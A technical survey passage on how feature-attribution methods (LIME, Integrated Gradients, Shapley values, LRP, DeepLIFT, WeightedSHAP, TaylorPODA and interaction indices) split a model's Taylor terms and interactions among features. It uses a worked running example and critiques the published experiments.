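Tang and colleagues exclude LIME from this scheme, describing it as "not decomposable under the Taylor framework", but offer no proof. Whether they are right depends on the version of LIME.

Suppose LIME uses a fixed set of masks, varied enough to determine every coefficient, and fits the surrogate without a penalty or feature selection. Each coefficient is then a fixed linear combination of the masked outputs, as Fanale (2026) points out in *GRALIS*. As before, each masked output is f(b) plus the sum of the effects J(S) of every group S whose members are all present. Let u_S be 1 when every member of S is present and 0 otherwise. LIME's coefficient for feature i is therefore the sum, over all groups S, of J(S) times LIME's share, which is the coefficient that the same regression would give feature i if the masked outputs were u_S.

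When S has one member, a linear surrogate fits u_S perfectly, so each independent effect goes entirely to its own feature. For larger groups, each member's amount depends on the kernel. With all 2ⁿ masks and the default kernel for tabular data, each member of S receives h^(|S| − 1), where h is, as before, the weighted share of masks in which a given feature is on. Features outside S receive nothing.

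Other choices of masks can give part of an interaction to a feature that has no role in it. The following is a calculation and not a published result. Take three features, give all masks equal weight and leave out the empty one. For the interaction of features 1 and 2, u_S is 1 on two of the seven remaining masks, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. By symmetry, features 1 and 2 have the same coefficient a. Let c be the coefficient of feature 3 and a₀ the intercept. Minimising the squared error gives

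- 7a₀ + 8a + 4c = 2
- 4a₀ + 6a + 2c = 2
- 4a₀ + 4a + 4c = 1

The solution is a₀ = −½, a = ⅝ and c = ⅛, so feature 3 receives an eighth of an interaction between the other two. In the running function, feature 3's score rises from 2 to 2.75, and the scores of features 1 and 2 are 6.75 and 3.75.

This happens because the features are correlated across the masks. Feature 2 is on in two of the four masks where feature 1 is on, and in two of the three remaining masks, where feature 1 is off. A random sample of masks will usually contain some such correlation.

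Feature selection is a more serious obstacle. In the earlier example with K = 2, feature 3 scored 2 in the function 3x₁ + 2x₃ but 0 in the full running function. Its share of its own independent effect fell from 1 to 0 because we added a term that does not contain it. No fixed set of shares can produce this change, so Tang and colleagues are right about LIME with feature selection. Fanale notes that the regression is linear again if we hold the selected features fixed. A penalty on the squared coefficients also preserves linearity, but it shrinks the scores, so a feature no longer receives all of its own independent effect.

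### Integrated Gradients

Gradient-based methods start from the gradient, which for the running function is (15, 6, 2) at the input (1, 1, 1). To turn these rates into contributions, a method multiplies each one by its feature's distance from the baseline. Where it measures the gradient also matters, because the rates for features 1 and 2 vary from point to point.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

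aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. For the running function, the point at fraction α is (α, α, α), where the gradient is (3 + 12α², 6α², 2). The average of α² between 0 and 1 is ⅓, so the scores are (7, 2, 2), which sum to 11.

Software approximates the integral with a finite number of points. Ten evenly spaced points, each in the middle of its interval, give (6.99, 1.995, 2). The error is usually small. When Deng and colleagues compared their formula with computed scores on quadratic models, the average discrepancy was 0.12%, which they attribute to approximating the integral.

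To find the shares, take one Taylor term I(κ) and let K = κ₁ + … + κₙ be its total power.

1. At fraction α, each difference xⱼ − bⱼ has shrunk by a factor of α, so the term equals α^K I(κ).
2. Differentiating with respect to xᵢ brings down the power κᵢ and removes one factor of α(xᵢ − bᵢ). Multiplying by xᵢ − bᵢ then gives κᵢ α^(K − 1) I(κ).
3. The average of α^(K − 1) between 0 and 1 is 1/K.

Feature i's share of the term is κᵢ/K, its own power divided by the total power. A term with only one feature goes entirely to that feature, and each term's shares sum to 1. In 6x₁²x₂, feature 1 has power 2 and feature 2 has power 1, so they receive 4 and 2 units.

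Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a more extreme example, (x₁ − b₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − b₂), where each feature is 2 above its baseline. The Shapley value splits the output of 2¹⁰¹ equally between the features, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to feature 1.

### How Integrated Gradients relates to the Shapley value

Sundararajan and Najmi describe Integrated Gradients as an analogue of the Aumann–Shapley method, which economists use to divide costs. Belahcen and Mussard (2026) make the connection concrete in a construction that Fanale discusses. They cut the distance between the baseline and the input into small steps, treat each step as a separate player, and compute the players' Shapley values.

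If we cut each feature's change into m equal steps and add up the Shapley values of its steps, feature 1 receives 4 − 1/m for the term 6x₁²x₂. With one step per feature, it receives 3, the ordinary Shapley value. With two steps it receives 3.5, with ten it receives 3.9, and as m grows its share approaches 4, the Integrated Gradients value. The share increases because expanding x₁² gives products of two different steps of feature 1, each of which interacts with a step of feature 2. The Shapley value splits each of these interactions equally among its three steps, two of which belong to feature 1, so feature 1 receives two-thirds.

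When every feature in a term has the same power, as in x₁x₂, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divide the term equally.

### The consistency failure

The Shapley value uses only the masked outputs. With a fixed baseline, these are the model's outputs at the corners of the box between the baseline and the input, as *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes. Integrated Gradients depends on what the model does inside the box, along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so it violates consistency.

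Again with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, the functions 6x₁²x₂ and 6x₁x₂² both output 6 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 therefore has the same marginal contributions in both, and a consistent method must give it the same score. Integrated Gradients gives it 4 in the first function and 2 in the second. Changing the function from 6x₁²x₂ to 7x₁x₂² raises feature 1's marginal contribution when feature 2 is present from 6 to 7, but lowers its Integrated Gradients score from 4 to 2⅓.

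The function x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂² shows a similar failure of the null-feature property. All its masked outputs are zero, so neither feature has any marginal contribution. But Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 ⅔ of the first term and ⅓ of the second, for a score of ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓, and gives feature 2 a score of ⅓ − ⅔ = −⅓. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, which applies to rules that use only masked outputs. Integrated Gradients satisfies a version of the property stated for the model itself, because a feature that does not affect f has a gradient of zero everywhere and therefore scores zero.

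*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) identifies a related difference that concerns a change in the input instead of the model. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls when feature i increases, raising feature i should not lower its score. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline has this property and Integrated Gradients does not. For example, if a function returns the smaller of two numbers and the second is held at 2, raising the first from 1 to 3 raises the output from 1 to 2. The first number's Integrated Gradients score drops from 1 to 0, because that number no longer limits the result, while its Shapley value rises from ½ to 1.

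### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution. If the baseline is (0, 0, 0) half the time and (1, 1, 1) half the time, the scores for the running function are the average of (7, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0), which is (3.5, 1, 1). They sum to 5.5, which equals the output, 11, minus the average baseline output, 5.5.

The shares are still κᵢ/K for each baseline. But the terms change with the baseline, so the final scores do not divide up any single set of terms.

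### Gradient × Input

Gradient × Input measures the gradient only at the input and multiplies it by the feature's value:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

For the running function, this gives (15, 6, 2), which sums to 23. Deng and colleagues classify the method as giving each feature one first-order term and ignoring everything else. Their proof expands the function around the input x and uses the expansion to estimate the output at zero:

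f(0) ≈ f(x) − Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

The products in the sum are first-order terms of this expansion, but the results for occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients use an expansion around the baseline. For the running function, the first-order terms around a baseline of zeros are 3, 0 and 2, rather than 15, 6 and 2. Readers who compare the formulas without noticing the different expansion points will misread what Gradient × Input does.

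Gradient × Input's shares around a baseline of zeros follow from the second step of the derivation for Integrated Gradients. Setting α = 1 there leaves κᵢ I(κ), so the method multiplies each term's value by the feature's power in that term. The last term of the running function has a value of 6, so feature 1 gets 2 × 6 = 12 from it and feature 2 gets 1 × 6 = 6, for a total of 18. In general, a term of total power K adds K times its value to the sum of the scores, so Gradient × Input exaggerates the higher-order terms.

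Deng and colleagues' numerical test doesn't detect this problem. They report an error of exactly zero for Gradient × Input on quadratic models and on a sigmoid network, presumably because they recompute the score with the method's own formula, which would make the two numbers identical.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains image networks that use convolutional layers. Such a layer produces several maps of the image, called channels, each with one activation for every position. Grad-CAM takes four steps:

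1. It averages the gradient over all positions in each channel.
2. It multiplies every activation by the average for its channel.
3. It adds up the results at each position across the channels.
4. It replaces negative totals with zero.

Deng and colleagues treat the activations as the features and omit the last step. They show that each score is then a first-order term of a linear model that Grad-CAM implicitly substitutes for the network. This result applies to the linear model, and the scores can look different when we compare them with the original function. If the three inputs of the running function were three positions in one channel, the average gradient would be 23/3, and so would the score at every position. Averaging the gradients would give feature 3 credit for an interaction between features 1 and 2.

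Fanale explains why any account based on fixed shares has to leave out Grad-CAM's last step. If we reverse the sign of a model's output, every term changes sign, so every score should too. Grad-CAM instead turns a positive score into zero.

### Passing scores back through a network

Layer-wise methods start with the output and divide it among the neurons in the layer before. They then divide each neuron's score among its own inputs and continue until they reach the features. A typical neuron computes y = σ(z₁ + … + zₙ + s), where zᵢ is an input multiplied by its weight, s is a constant called the bias, and σ is the activation function. The methods differ in how they divide the neuron's score:

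- **LRP-ε**, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, divides it in proportion to zᵢ/(z₁ + … + zₙ + s). It adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator to avoid division by zero.
- **LRP-αβ** separates the positive zᵢ from the negative ones. It distributes α times the score among the positive inputs and −β times the score among the negative inputs, usually with α − β = 1. Deng and colleagues write β with the opposite sign.
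- **Deep Taylor** is LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, so negative inputs receive nothing.
- **DeepLIFT Rescale** compares the neuron with its state at the baseline and divides the score in proportion to the change in each zᵢ.
- **DeepLIFT RevealCancel** first treats the positive changes as one player and the negative changes as another, and gives each its Shapley value. It then divides each group's part in proportion to the changes.
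- **Deep SHAP** gives each input to the neuron its Shapley value for that neuron.

These rules need a network, so we have to write the running function as one. It happens that

6x₁²x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)³ + (x₂ − x₁)³ − 2x₂³

Three hidden neurons can therefore compute the interaction by each cubing the sum of its inputs, while two more neurons pass on x₁ and x₃ unchanged. At the input (1, 1, 1), the first three neurons contribute 8, 0 and −2 to the output, and the other two contribute 3 and 2.

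DeepLIFT Rescale, with a baseline of zeros, divides the 8 equally between features 1 and 2, gives the −2 to feature 2, and gets nothing from the second neuron. The scores are (7, 2, 2). LRP-ε gives the same result when ε is negligible.

Deep SHAP treats the second cubing neuron differently. Its inputs, −1 and 1, cancel, but each has a non-zero Shapley value. Feature 1 receives −1 and feature 2 receives 1, so the final scores are (6, 3, 2). RevealCancel gives the same scores.

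Deep Taylor ignores the −2 and splits the output of 11 among the three positive contributions in the ratio 3 : 2 : 8, giving scores of about (5.92, 3.38, 1.69). Feature 3 now receives less than 2 because it absorbs part of the −2, which came from a neuron that does not use feature 3.

### Results that hold for one layer

Deng and colleagues derive the shares for these rules by treating one neuron as the model and the neurons that feed it as the features. For a single neuron, DeepLIFT Rescale is the same as Integrated Gradients, so the share is κᵢ/K. The two methods match because the neuron's gradient with respect to each input is that input's weight times a common function of the total, so the integral splits in proportion to the changes in zᵢ. For Deep SHAP, the share is 1/|S|.

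RevealCancel splits every term that mixes positive and negative inputs equally between the two groups, then divides each half among the group's inputs according to their powers. LRP-αβ multiplies each term that contains positive inputs by α and divides the result among those inputs according to their powers. It also gives positive inputs part of the terms that contain only negative inputs, which is why feature 3 received part of the −2.

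In the network for the running function, the output is a plain sum of the hidden neurons, so DeepLIFT Rescale matches Integrated Gradients for the whole function and Deep SHAP matches the Shapley value. This is no longer true when one curved neuron feeds into another, as in f(x) = ((x₁ + x₂)² + x₃)², which equals 25 at (1, 1, 1). The baseline is again zero.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
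|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10⅔ | 10⅔ | 3⅔ |
| Deep SHAP | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 10⅓ | 10⅓ | 4⅓ |

The outer neuron receives 4 from the inner neuron and 1 from x₃. DeepLIFT Rescale and Deep SHAP both divide the 25 into 20 and 5, then divide the 20 equally between features 1 and 2. The inner neuron is a single input to the outer neuron, but it contains two features and a square, so the terms of the whole function differ from the outer neuron's terms in both their powers and their number of features.

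The formulas for these rules in Deng and colleagues' table are therefore correct for each layer but do not describe a deep network's final scores. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this when they leave the layer-wise methods out of their numerical test. Sarpong and Commey mention a case in which the difference disappears. When the input moves in very small increments, the ratio of changes that DeepLIFT Rescale uses is almost a gradient, so Rescale approaches Integrated Gradients.

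LRP-ε is an exception, because Deng and colleagues show that it equals Gradient × Input for the whole network when every activation is a ReLU. An active ReLU neuron outputs its total unchanged, so dividing its score by its total leaves only the gradient. An inactive neuron passes nothing back. Repeating this through all the layers gives Gradient × Input. The equality requires a negligible ε. Sarpong and Commey state it for networks without biases. With biases, it also requires each bias to appear in the denominator and keep its part of the score. The running function's network does not use ReLU, so LRP-ε gives (7, 2, 2) and Gradient × Input gives (15, 6, 2).

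In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros then gives the same scores as Gradient × Input and LRP-ε, and the scores sum to the output.

### A game played backwards

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes LRP-αβ for a whole ReLU network instead of one layer. It represents the backward pass as a game in which two players move a token from the output towards the input. At an active neuron, the token moves through either the positive or the negative weights, and the turn passes to the opponent if the weight is negative. The player whose turn it is chooses the next neuron at random, with probabilities that match LRP's proportions. These probabilities are the best strategy when the game rewards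 randomness. The token can also leave the game through a bias or the stabiliser ε, which accounts for the part of the score that never reaches the input.

A feature's LRP score is the output times the difference between two weighted counts of visits to that feature, one for each player's turns. A simpler version of the game produces the gradient in the same way.

This account uses game theory but has little in common with the Shapley value, because its players are not features and no feature is ever absent. It usefully complements the Taylor account by explaining how a score moves through the network, but it does not specify what share of an interaction each feature receives.

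### GRALIS, a hybrid of two rules

Fanale's GRALIS combines the Shapley value with Integrated Gradients. For feature i and each coalition S of other features, it moves i and the members of S together from the baseline to the input, keeping the rest at the baseline. It averages the gradient for feature i along this path and multiplies that average by the feature's change from its baseline value. It then averages the results over coalitions using the Shapley weights, which it can adjust with a kernel.

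Without the kernel adjustment, the method gives each feature in an interaction of d features only 1/d² of the term, so together they receive 1/d of it. The Shapley weights and the gradient average each contribute one factor of 1/d.

Fanale proves this for functions in which no feature has a power above 1. The extension to other powers, where the share becomes κᵢ/(K|S|), is also a calculation and follows from the derivation above. In the running function, feature 1 receives 2 of the disputed 6 units and feature 2 receives 1, so the scores are (5, 1, 2). The combined rule leaves 3 units unassigned, even though each of the two original rules accounts for the whole output.

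### The fourteen methods

The table gives the shares of a term that involves the features in S, with powers κ and total power K. The last column applies each method to the running function with a baseline of zeros, except for Prediction Difference and Expected Gradients, which use zeros and ones equally often. In that column, Occlusion-patch uses the two blocks, Grad-CAM uses the single channel, and the six layer-wise rules use the cubing network.

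| Method | Feature i's share | Shares describe | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 if the term contains i | The whole model | 9, 6, 2 |
| Occlusion-patch | 1 if the term contains any feature in i's block | The whole model | 11, 6, 11 |
| Prediction Difference | As occlusion, averaged over baselines | The whole model | 4.5, 3, 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/\|S\| | The whole model | 6, 3, 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | κᵢ/K | The whole model | 7, 2, 2 |
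| Expected Gradients | κᵢ/K, averaged over baselines | The whole model | 3.5, 1, 1 |
| Gradient × Input | κᵢ around zero; first-order terms only around x | The whole model | 15, 6, 2 |
| Grad-CAM | First-order terms only | A linear substitute, before negative scores become zero | 7⅔, 7⅔, 7⅔ |
| LRP-ε | As Gradient × Input | A whole ReLU network | 7, 2, 2 |
| LRP-αβ | α or −β times i's part of the powers among inputs of its sign, plus part of the terms with only the opposite sign | One layer | 5.92, 3.38, 1.69 (α = 1, β = 0) |
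| Deep Taylor | As LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 | One layer | 5.92, 3.38, 1.69 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | κᵢ/K | One layer | 7, 2, 2 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | i's part of the powers among inputs of its sign, halved if the term mixes signs | One layer | 6, 3, 2 |
| Deep SHAP | 1/\|S\| | One layer | 6, 3, 2 |

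## Judging and choosing the shares of interactions

The fourteen methods produce nine different lists of scores for the running example f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₃ + 6x₁²x₂. Some of these lists contain plain mistakes, such as crediting feature 3 with an interaction between features 1 and 2. Others differ only in how they split that interaction. General principles can rule out the mistakes, but finding one that determines the split is much harder.

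### Three principles

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution:

1. The method should account for almost all of the Taylor terms, so that the approximation error is small.
2. It should give no part of a term to a feature that does not appear in it.
3. It should allocate every term exactly once, so that the shares of each term sum to 1.

| Principle | Methods that fail it |
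|---|---|
| Small approximation error | Gradient × Input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM |
| Nothing to unrelated features | Occlusion-patch, LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor |
| Every term exactly once | Occlusion, Occlusion-patch, Prediction Difference |

The other six pass all three: the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel and Deep SHAP.

Gradient × Input ignores higher-order terms only if we expand the function around the input, as Deng and colleagues do. If we expand it around a baseline of zeros, the method overcounts these terms, which breaks the third principle instead of the first. For most of the layer-wise methods, the conclusions apply to a single layer and may not hold for a deep network's final scores.

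The six methods that pass still give different attributions. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives (7, 2, 2) and the Shapley value gives (6, 3, 2). The principles also allow much stranger answers. A method could give all 6 units of the interaction term to feature 1, or even 60 to feature 1 and −54 to feature 2, and still allocate the term exactly once and only to features that appear in it.

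Deng and colleagues suggest choosing a method to suit the task, and they do not claim that following the principles makes a method ideal. For images, they think the Shapley value may be more suitable, because Integrated Gradients tends to give brighter pixels a larger part of an interaction. A pixel's share of a single term depends only on its power in that term, but its brightness affects which terms are large. In the earlier example of (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (1, 3), the interaction consists of 3x₁²x₂ = 9 and 3x₁x₂² = 27. Integrated Gradients splits the total of 36 into 15 and 21, while the Shapley value gives each pixel 18. Whether this is a bias is debatable, since the unequal split also makes the Integrated Gradients scores proportional to the inputs for this function.

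### Testing the formulas and the principles

Deng and colleagues checked their formulas by recomputing the scores of seven methods from first- and second-order Taylor terms. The table gives the full results for two models trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each figure is the average error as a percentage of the overall size of the actual scores.

| Method | Quadratic polynomial | Three-layer sigmoid network |
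|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 2.46% |
| Occlusion-patch (2 × 2 pixels) | 0 | 2.36% |
| Prediction Difference | 0 | 2.69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12% | 0.82% |
| Expected Gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1.18% |

These errors are small, but the test was easy. A quadratic has no terms above the second order, so the zeros in its column follow from algebra. The baselines for the sigmoid network were close to the input. The test also left out the layer-wise methods.

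Because the experiment stops at the second order, it also can't show the main difference between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. A second-order interaction has the form xᵢxⱼ, in which both features have a power of 1, so both methods split it equally, and their formulas predict identical scores from the same baseline. The formulas differ on terms such as 6x₁²x₂, which the proofs cover but the experiment doesn't test.

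Deng and colleagues also compared the principles with two existing measures of quality. One is infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the effect of a change to the input. If p is the change and a the list of scores, infidelity is the average of

[p · a − (f(x) − f(x − p))]²

They removed squares of pixels from MNIST digits and tested a fully connected and a convolutional network. Methods that followed all three principles usually had lower infidelity.

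This result may depend on what the test removes. If we remove one feature at a time from the running function, occlusion has an infidelity of zero, because its scores are the drops in output that the test measures. Yet occlusion fails the third principle. If we remove features 1 and 2 together, the output falls by 9. Occlusion predicts a fall of 15, while the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both predict 9. So a test that removes groups of pixels favours methods that don't count interactions twice.

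The other measure uses photographs in which someone has drawn a box around the object. For a box of m pixels, the measure is the fraction of the m highest-scoring pixels that lie inside it. Deng and colleagues tested explanations of two standard image networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, on images whose box covered less than a third of the picture. Methods that followed all three principles did slightly better on average. This is weak support for the principles, because a network might recognise a boat partly by the water around it, and an accurate explanation would then give high scores to pixels outside the box. Deng and colleagues also caution that human intuition about where the object is may not match how the network reaches its answer.

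### WeightedSHAP: tuning the weights on coalition sizes

If no principle determines the split, a method can tune it for a particular purpose. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, do this by changing the weights that the Shapley value places on coalitions of different sizes. For each feature, let Δⱼ be its average marginal contribution to coalitions of j − 1 other features. The Shapley value is the plain average of Δ₁, …, Δₙ. WeightedSHAP uses a weighted average:

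aᵢ = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

The weights cannot be negative, must sum to 1 and are the same for every feature. For the running function, the averages are:

| | Δ₁ (joins first) | Δ₂ (joins second) | Δ₃ (joins last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Feature 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Equal weights give the Shapley values (6, 3, 2), and putting all the weight on Δ₃ gives the occlusion scores (9, 6, 2). The scores sum to 11 only when w₁ = w₃, so WeightedSHAP generally does not satisfy additivity. Kwon and Zou defend this by arguing that multiplying every score by the same constant would not change the ranking of the features. This is a good argument if the user only wants a ranking, but not if they want to know how much of the prediction each feature accounts for.

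To choose the weights, Kwon and Zou measure how quickly the top-ranked features recover the prediction:

1. Rank the features by the absolute value of their scores.
2. Add them one at a time in that order, recording the gap between the prediction and the masked output after each step.
3. Add up the gaps.

They call the total AUP, the area under the prediction recovery error curve, and a smaller AUP is better. If we add the features of the running function in the order 1, 2, 3, the masked outputs are 3, 9 and 11. The gaps from the full output of 11 are 8, 2 and 0, so the AUP is 10. In the order 1, 3, 2, the gaps are 8, 6 and 0, so the AUP is 14.

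Kwon and Zou show that equal weights can be a poor choice when features are correlated. They simulated a linear model with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair. The Shapley value had an error area of 1.65, compared with 1.49 for the last marginal contribution, Δ₁₀₀, used alone. But when estimated from samples, Δ₁₀₀ had an estimation error about 50% higher than the Shapley value's. WeightedSHAP reduced the error area to 0.77, and its estimation error fell between the other two.

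On real data, Kwon and Zou had WeightedSHAP choose from 13 sets of weights, including the Shapley value's equal weights, so its error area can never be larger than the Shapley value's when both use the same estimates. They also ran a more informative test of how well the model performed with only the top-ranked features. They measured this by AUC, which shows how well a classifier separates two classes, with 1 being perfect. On a fraud dataset, the 14 features that WeightedSHAP ranked highest gave an AUC of 0.995, a level the Shapley ranking did not reach with any number of features.

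### TaylorPODA: tuning each interaction separately

In WeightedSHAP, one set of weights governs every interaction. Tang and colleagues designed TaylorPODA to tune the split of each interaction separately while keeping the total fixed. They require three properties, which they call postulates:

- Precision: each feature receives all of its own independent effect and none of any other feature's.
- Federation: only the features in an interaction receive any part of it.
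- Zero-discrepancy: the scores and the baseline output sum to f(x), which is additivity under another name.

The score of feature i is

aᵢ = f(x) − v(N without i) − Σ (1 − ξᵢ,ₛ) J(S)

where the sum runs over all groups S that contain i and at least one other feature. The number ξᵢ,ₛ is feature i's share of the interaction. It lies between 0 and 1, and the shares within each group sum to 1.

The first part of the formula, f(x) − v(N without i), is the occlusion score, which includes every interaction involving feature i in full. The sum then subtracts the other features' shares of those interactions. If feature 2's share of the 6 disputed units is ξ, TaylorPODA's scores for the running function are (9 − 6ξ, 6ξ, 2). Setting ξ to ½ gives the Shapley values, and setting it to ⅓ gives the Integrated Gradients scores.

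WeightedSHAP fails only one of the three postulates, zero-discrepancy, when its weights sum to 1, as Kwon and Zou require. Tang and colleagues report that it also fails precision because its weights multiply the independent effects too, but weights that sum to 1 leave those effects unchanged. For example, feature 3 in the table above scores 2 whichever such weights are used.

TaylorPODA sets the shares by drawing 16 random candidates for each prediction and keeping the one with the smallest error area. The candidates come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of positive numbers that sum to 1. With the settings that Tang and colleagues chose, every possible split of an interaction is equally likely. Sixteen candidates are too few to cover this space thoroughly, since a dataset with nine features has 502 groups of two or more, and their splits involve 1,793 free numbers.

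Tang and colleagues explained 100 held-out predictions from each of six tabular datasets. The models were smooth neural networks, ReLU networks and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They gave WeightedSHAP 16 candidates. Each cell below lists the average error areas of the Shapley value, WeightedSHAP and TaylorPODA, in that order.

| Dataset | Smooth network | ReLU network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
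| Cancer | 0.874 / 0.519 / 0.601 | 0.241 / 0.161 / 0.170 | 0.280 / 0.220 / 0.252 |
| Rice | 0.668 / 0.470 / 0.493 | 0.118 / 0.093 / 0.068 | 0.325 / 0.219 / 0.249 |
| Titanic | 0.516 / 0.392 / 0.444 | 0.483 / 0.322 / 0.404 | 0.916 / 0.541 / 0.755 |
| Abalone | 0.161 / 0.104 / 0.092 | 0.171 / 0.103 / 0.098 | 0.226 / 0.154 / 0.154 |
| California | 0.186 / 0.133 / 0.154 | 0.190 / 0.141 / 0.158 | 0.362 / 0.246 / 0.310 |
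| Concrete | 0.274 / 0.226 / 0.221 | 0.273 / 0.223 / 0.226 | 0.574 / 0.422 / 0.477 |

TaylorPODA beat the Shapley value in all 18 comparisons. Against WeightedSHAP, it won four, lost 13 and tied one, although many of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the averages. It also lost to plain occlusion, which involves no tuning, in three cases. For the ReLU network trained on the Titanic data, for example, occlusion had an error area of 0.330, compared with 0.404 for TaylorPODA.

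Keeping the scores additive may have made TaylorPODA somewhat less accurate by this measure, since WeightedSHAP doesn't have this constraint. The poor search may also explain part of the gap, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

### Optimising the measure that the test reports

TaylorPODA and WeightedSHAP both minimise the error area that the table reports. They each kept the best of 16 attempts, while the Shapley value, LIME and occlusion had one attempt each. Keeping the best of several attempts lowers the error area even when the attempts are arbitrary. Splitting the 6 disputed units in the running function at random gives an average error area of about 12.1, but the best of 16 random splits almost always reaches 10, which the Shapley value reaches without any search.

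The error area also depends only on the ranking of the features. Any share for feature 2 between ⅓ and ¾ produces the ranking 1, 2, 3 and the same error area of 10. Feature 2 can therefore score anything from 2 to 4.5 units, depending on the random draw. If the model is just 6x₁x₂, every split has an error area of 6. TaylorPODA will then give the two interchangeable features different scores, and a second run may reverse their order. The method therefore breaks symmetry, although it satisfies additivity.

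Tang and colleagues also report how well the model performs with only the top-ranked features, using measures that neither method optimises directly. For regression, wherever the methods differ in error area, the one that does better on it also does better on these measures. For classification, most scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the methods. On the Titanic data with a smooth network, the AUC was 0.973 for TaylorPODA, 0.969 for the Shapley value and 0.964 for WeightedSHAP, with wide, overlapping uncertainty ranges. All these measures also depend on the ranking, so they cannot show that TaylorPODA assigns the right amounts.

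### Averages in place of a baseline

TaylorPODA's theory also treats absent features differently from its experiments. The postulates refer to Taylor terms around one baseline, and those terms equal the dividends when the masked outputs are computed from that baseline. But Tang and colleagues define a masked output as an average over values of the absent features. They computed these averages with Kwon and Zou's software, which trains a separate model to estimate conditional averages.

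Additivity still holds after this change, because the dividends sum to the difference between the full and empty masked outputs under any removal rule, but precision may fail. Suppose again that the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, in a dataset where x₂ always copies x₁. With conditional averages, the dividends for the input (1, 1) are ½ for each feature and −½ for the pair. If feature 1's share of the pair is ξ, TaylorPODA gives feature 1 a score of ½ − ξ/2 and feature 2 a score of ξ/2. The model's only Taylor term is x₁, so precision requires feature 2 to score zero, but its score can be anything between 0 and ½.

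The formula still divides the masked outputs consistently, but the Taylor expansion no longer describes the quantities being divided. Using marginal averages would depart less from the theory, because a feature that the model ignores would still score zero. Using a single fixed baseline would remove the mismatch for smooth models whose Taylor series converges.

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has far too many groups of pixels to compute every dividend, so Tang and colleagues ignore groups above a chosen size, arguing that most dividends in trained networks are close to zero. However, the formula starts from occlusion scores, so each member of an ignored group receives the group's whole interaction. In the study-room example, with a limit of two features per group, the desk, the lamp and the book would each receive the full joint effect of 2. The scores would sum to 9 instead of 5, and TaylorPODA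 would lose the additivity that distinguishes it from WeightedSHAP.

### Leaving interactions undivided

A user who doesn't need a single score for every feature can leave interactions undivided. For the running function, the explanation would give 3 units to feature 1, 2 units to feature 3 and 6 units to features 1 and 2 together. It would account for the whole output without arbitrarily dividing the 6 units between features 1 and 2, although the baseline still determines what counts as an interaction.

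Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extend the Shapley value to produce such explanations. The user chooses k, the largest group that can receive a score. The rules are:

- A group with fewer than k features scores its dividend.
- The index divides the dividend of any group with k or more features equally among its subsets of size k.

The result is the Shapley value when k = 1 and the explanation just given for the running function when k = 2. A higher k divides joint effects less but makes the explanation longer. In the study-room example, k = 2 gives 3 to the book and ⅔ to each of the three pairs, while k = 3 leaves the joint effect of 2 undivided.

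The "Taylor" in the name refers to an expansion of the expected masked output, not of the model f. Dhamdhere and colleagues give each feature a probability of being present and expand the expected output as a function of those probabilities. The index therefore ignores the powers in the model's formula.

*Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that two older indices for groups, the Shapley interaction index and the Banzhaf interaction index, lack additivity. In the study-room example, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1, so the pairs receive a total of 3 units for a joint effect of 2. This index can also miss interactions. For a majority vote among three features, it gives every pair a score of zero, although no feature can decide the vote alone. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair ⅓.

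The removal rule also affects interaction scores. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) finds that the Shapley-Taylor index is guaranteed to give no credit to features the model ignores when the index uses marginal averages, but not when it uses conditional averages.

Language provides clear cases where dividing an interaction loses information. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-feature methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which suggests that the model treats each word as praise. An interaction score can show that the praise comes from the combination. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of film reviews, where one interaction that captured the negation in "won't be disappointed" equalled 78% of the total change in the model's score.

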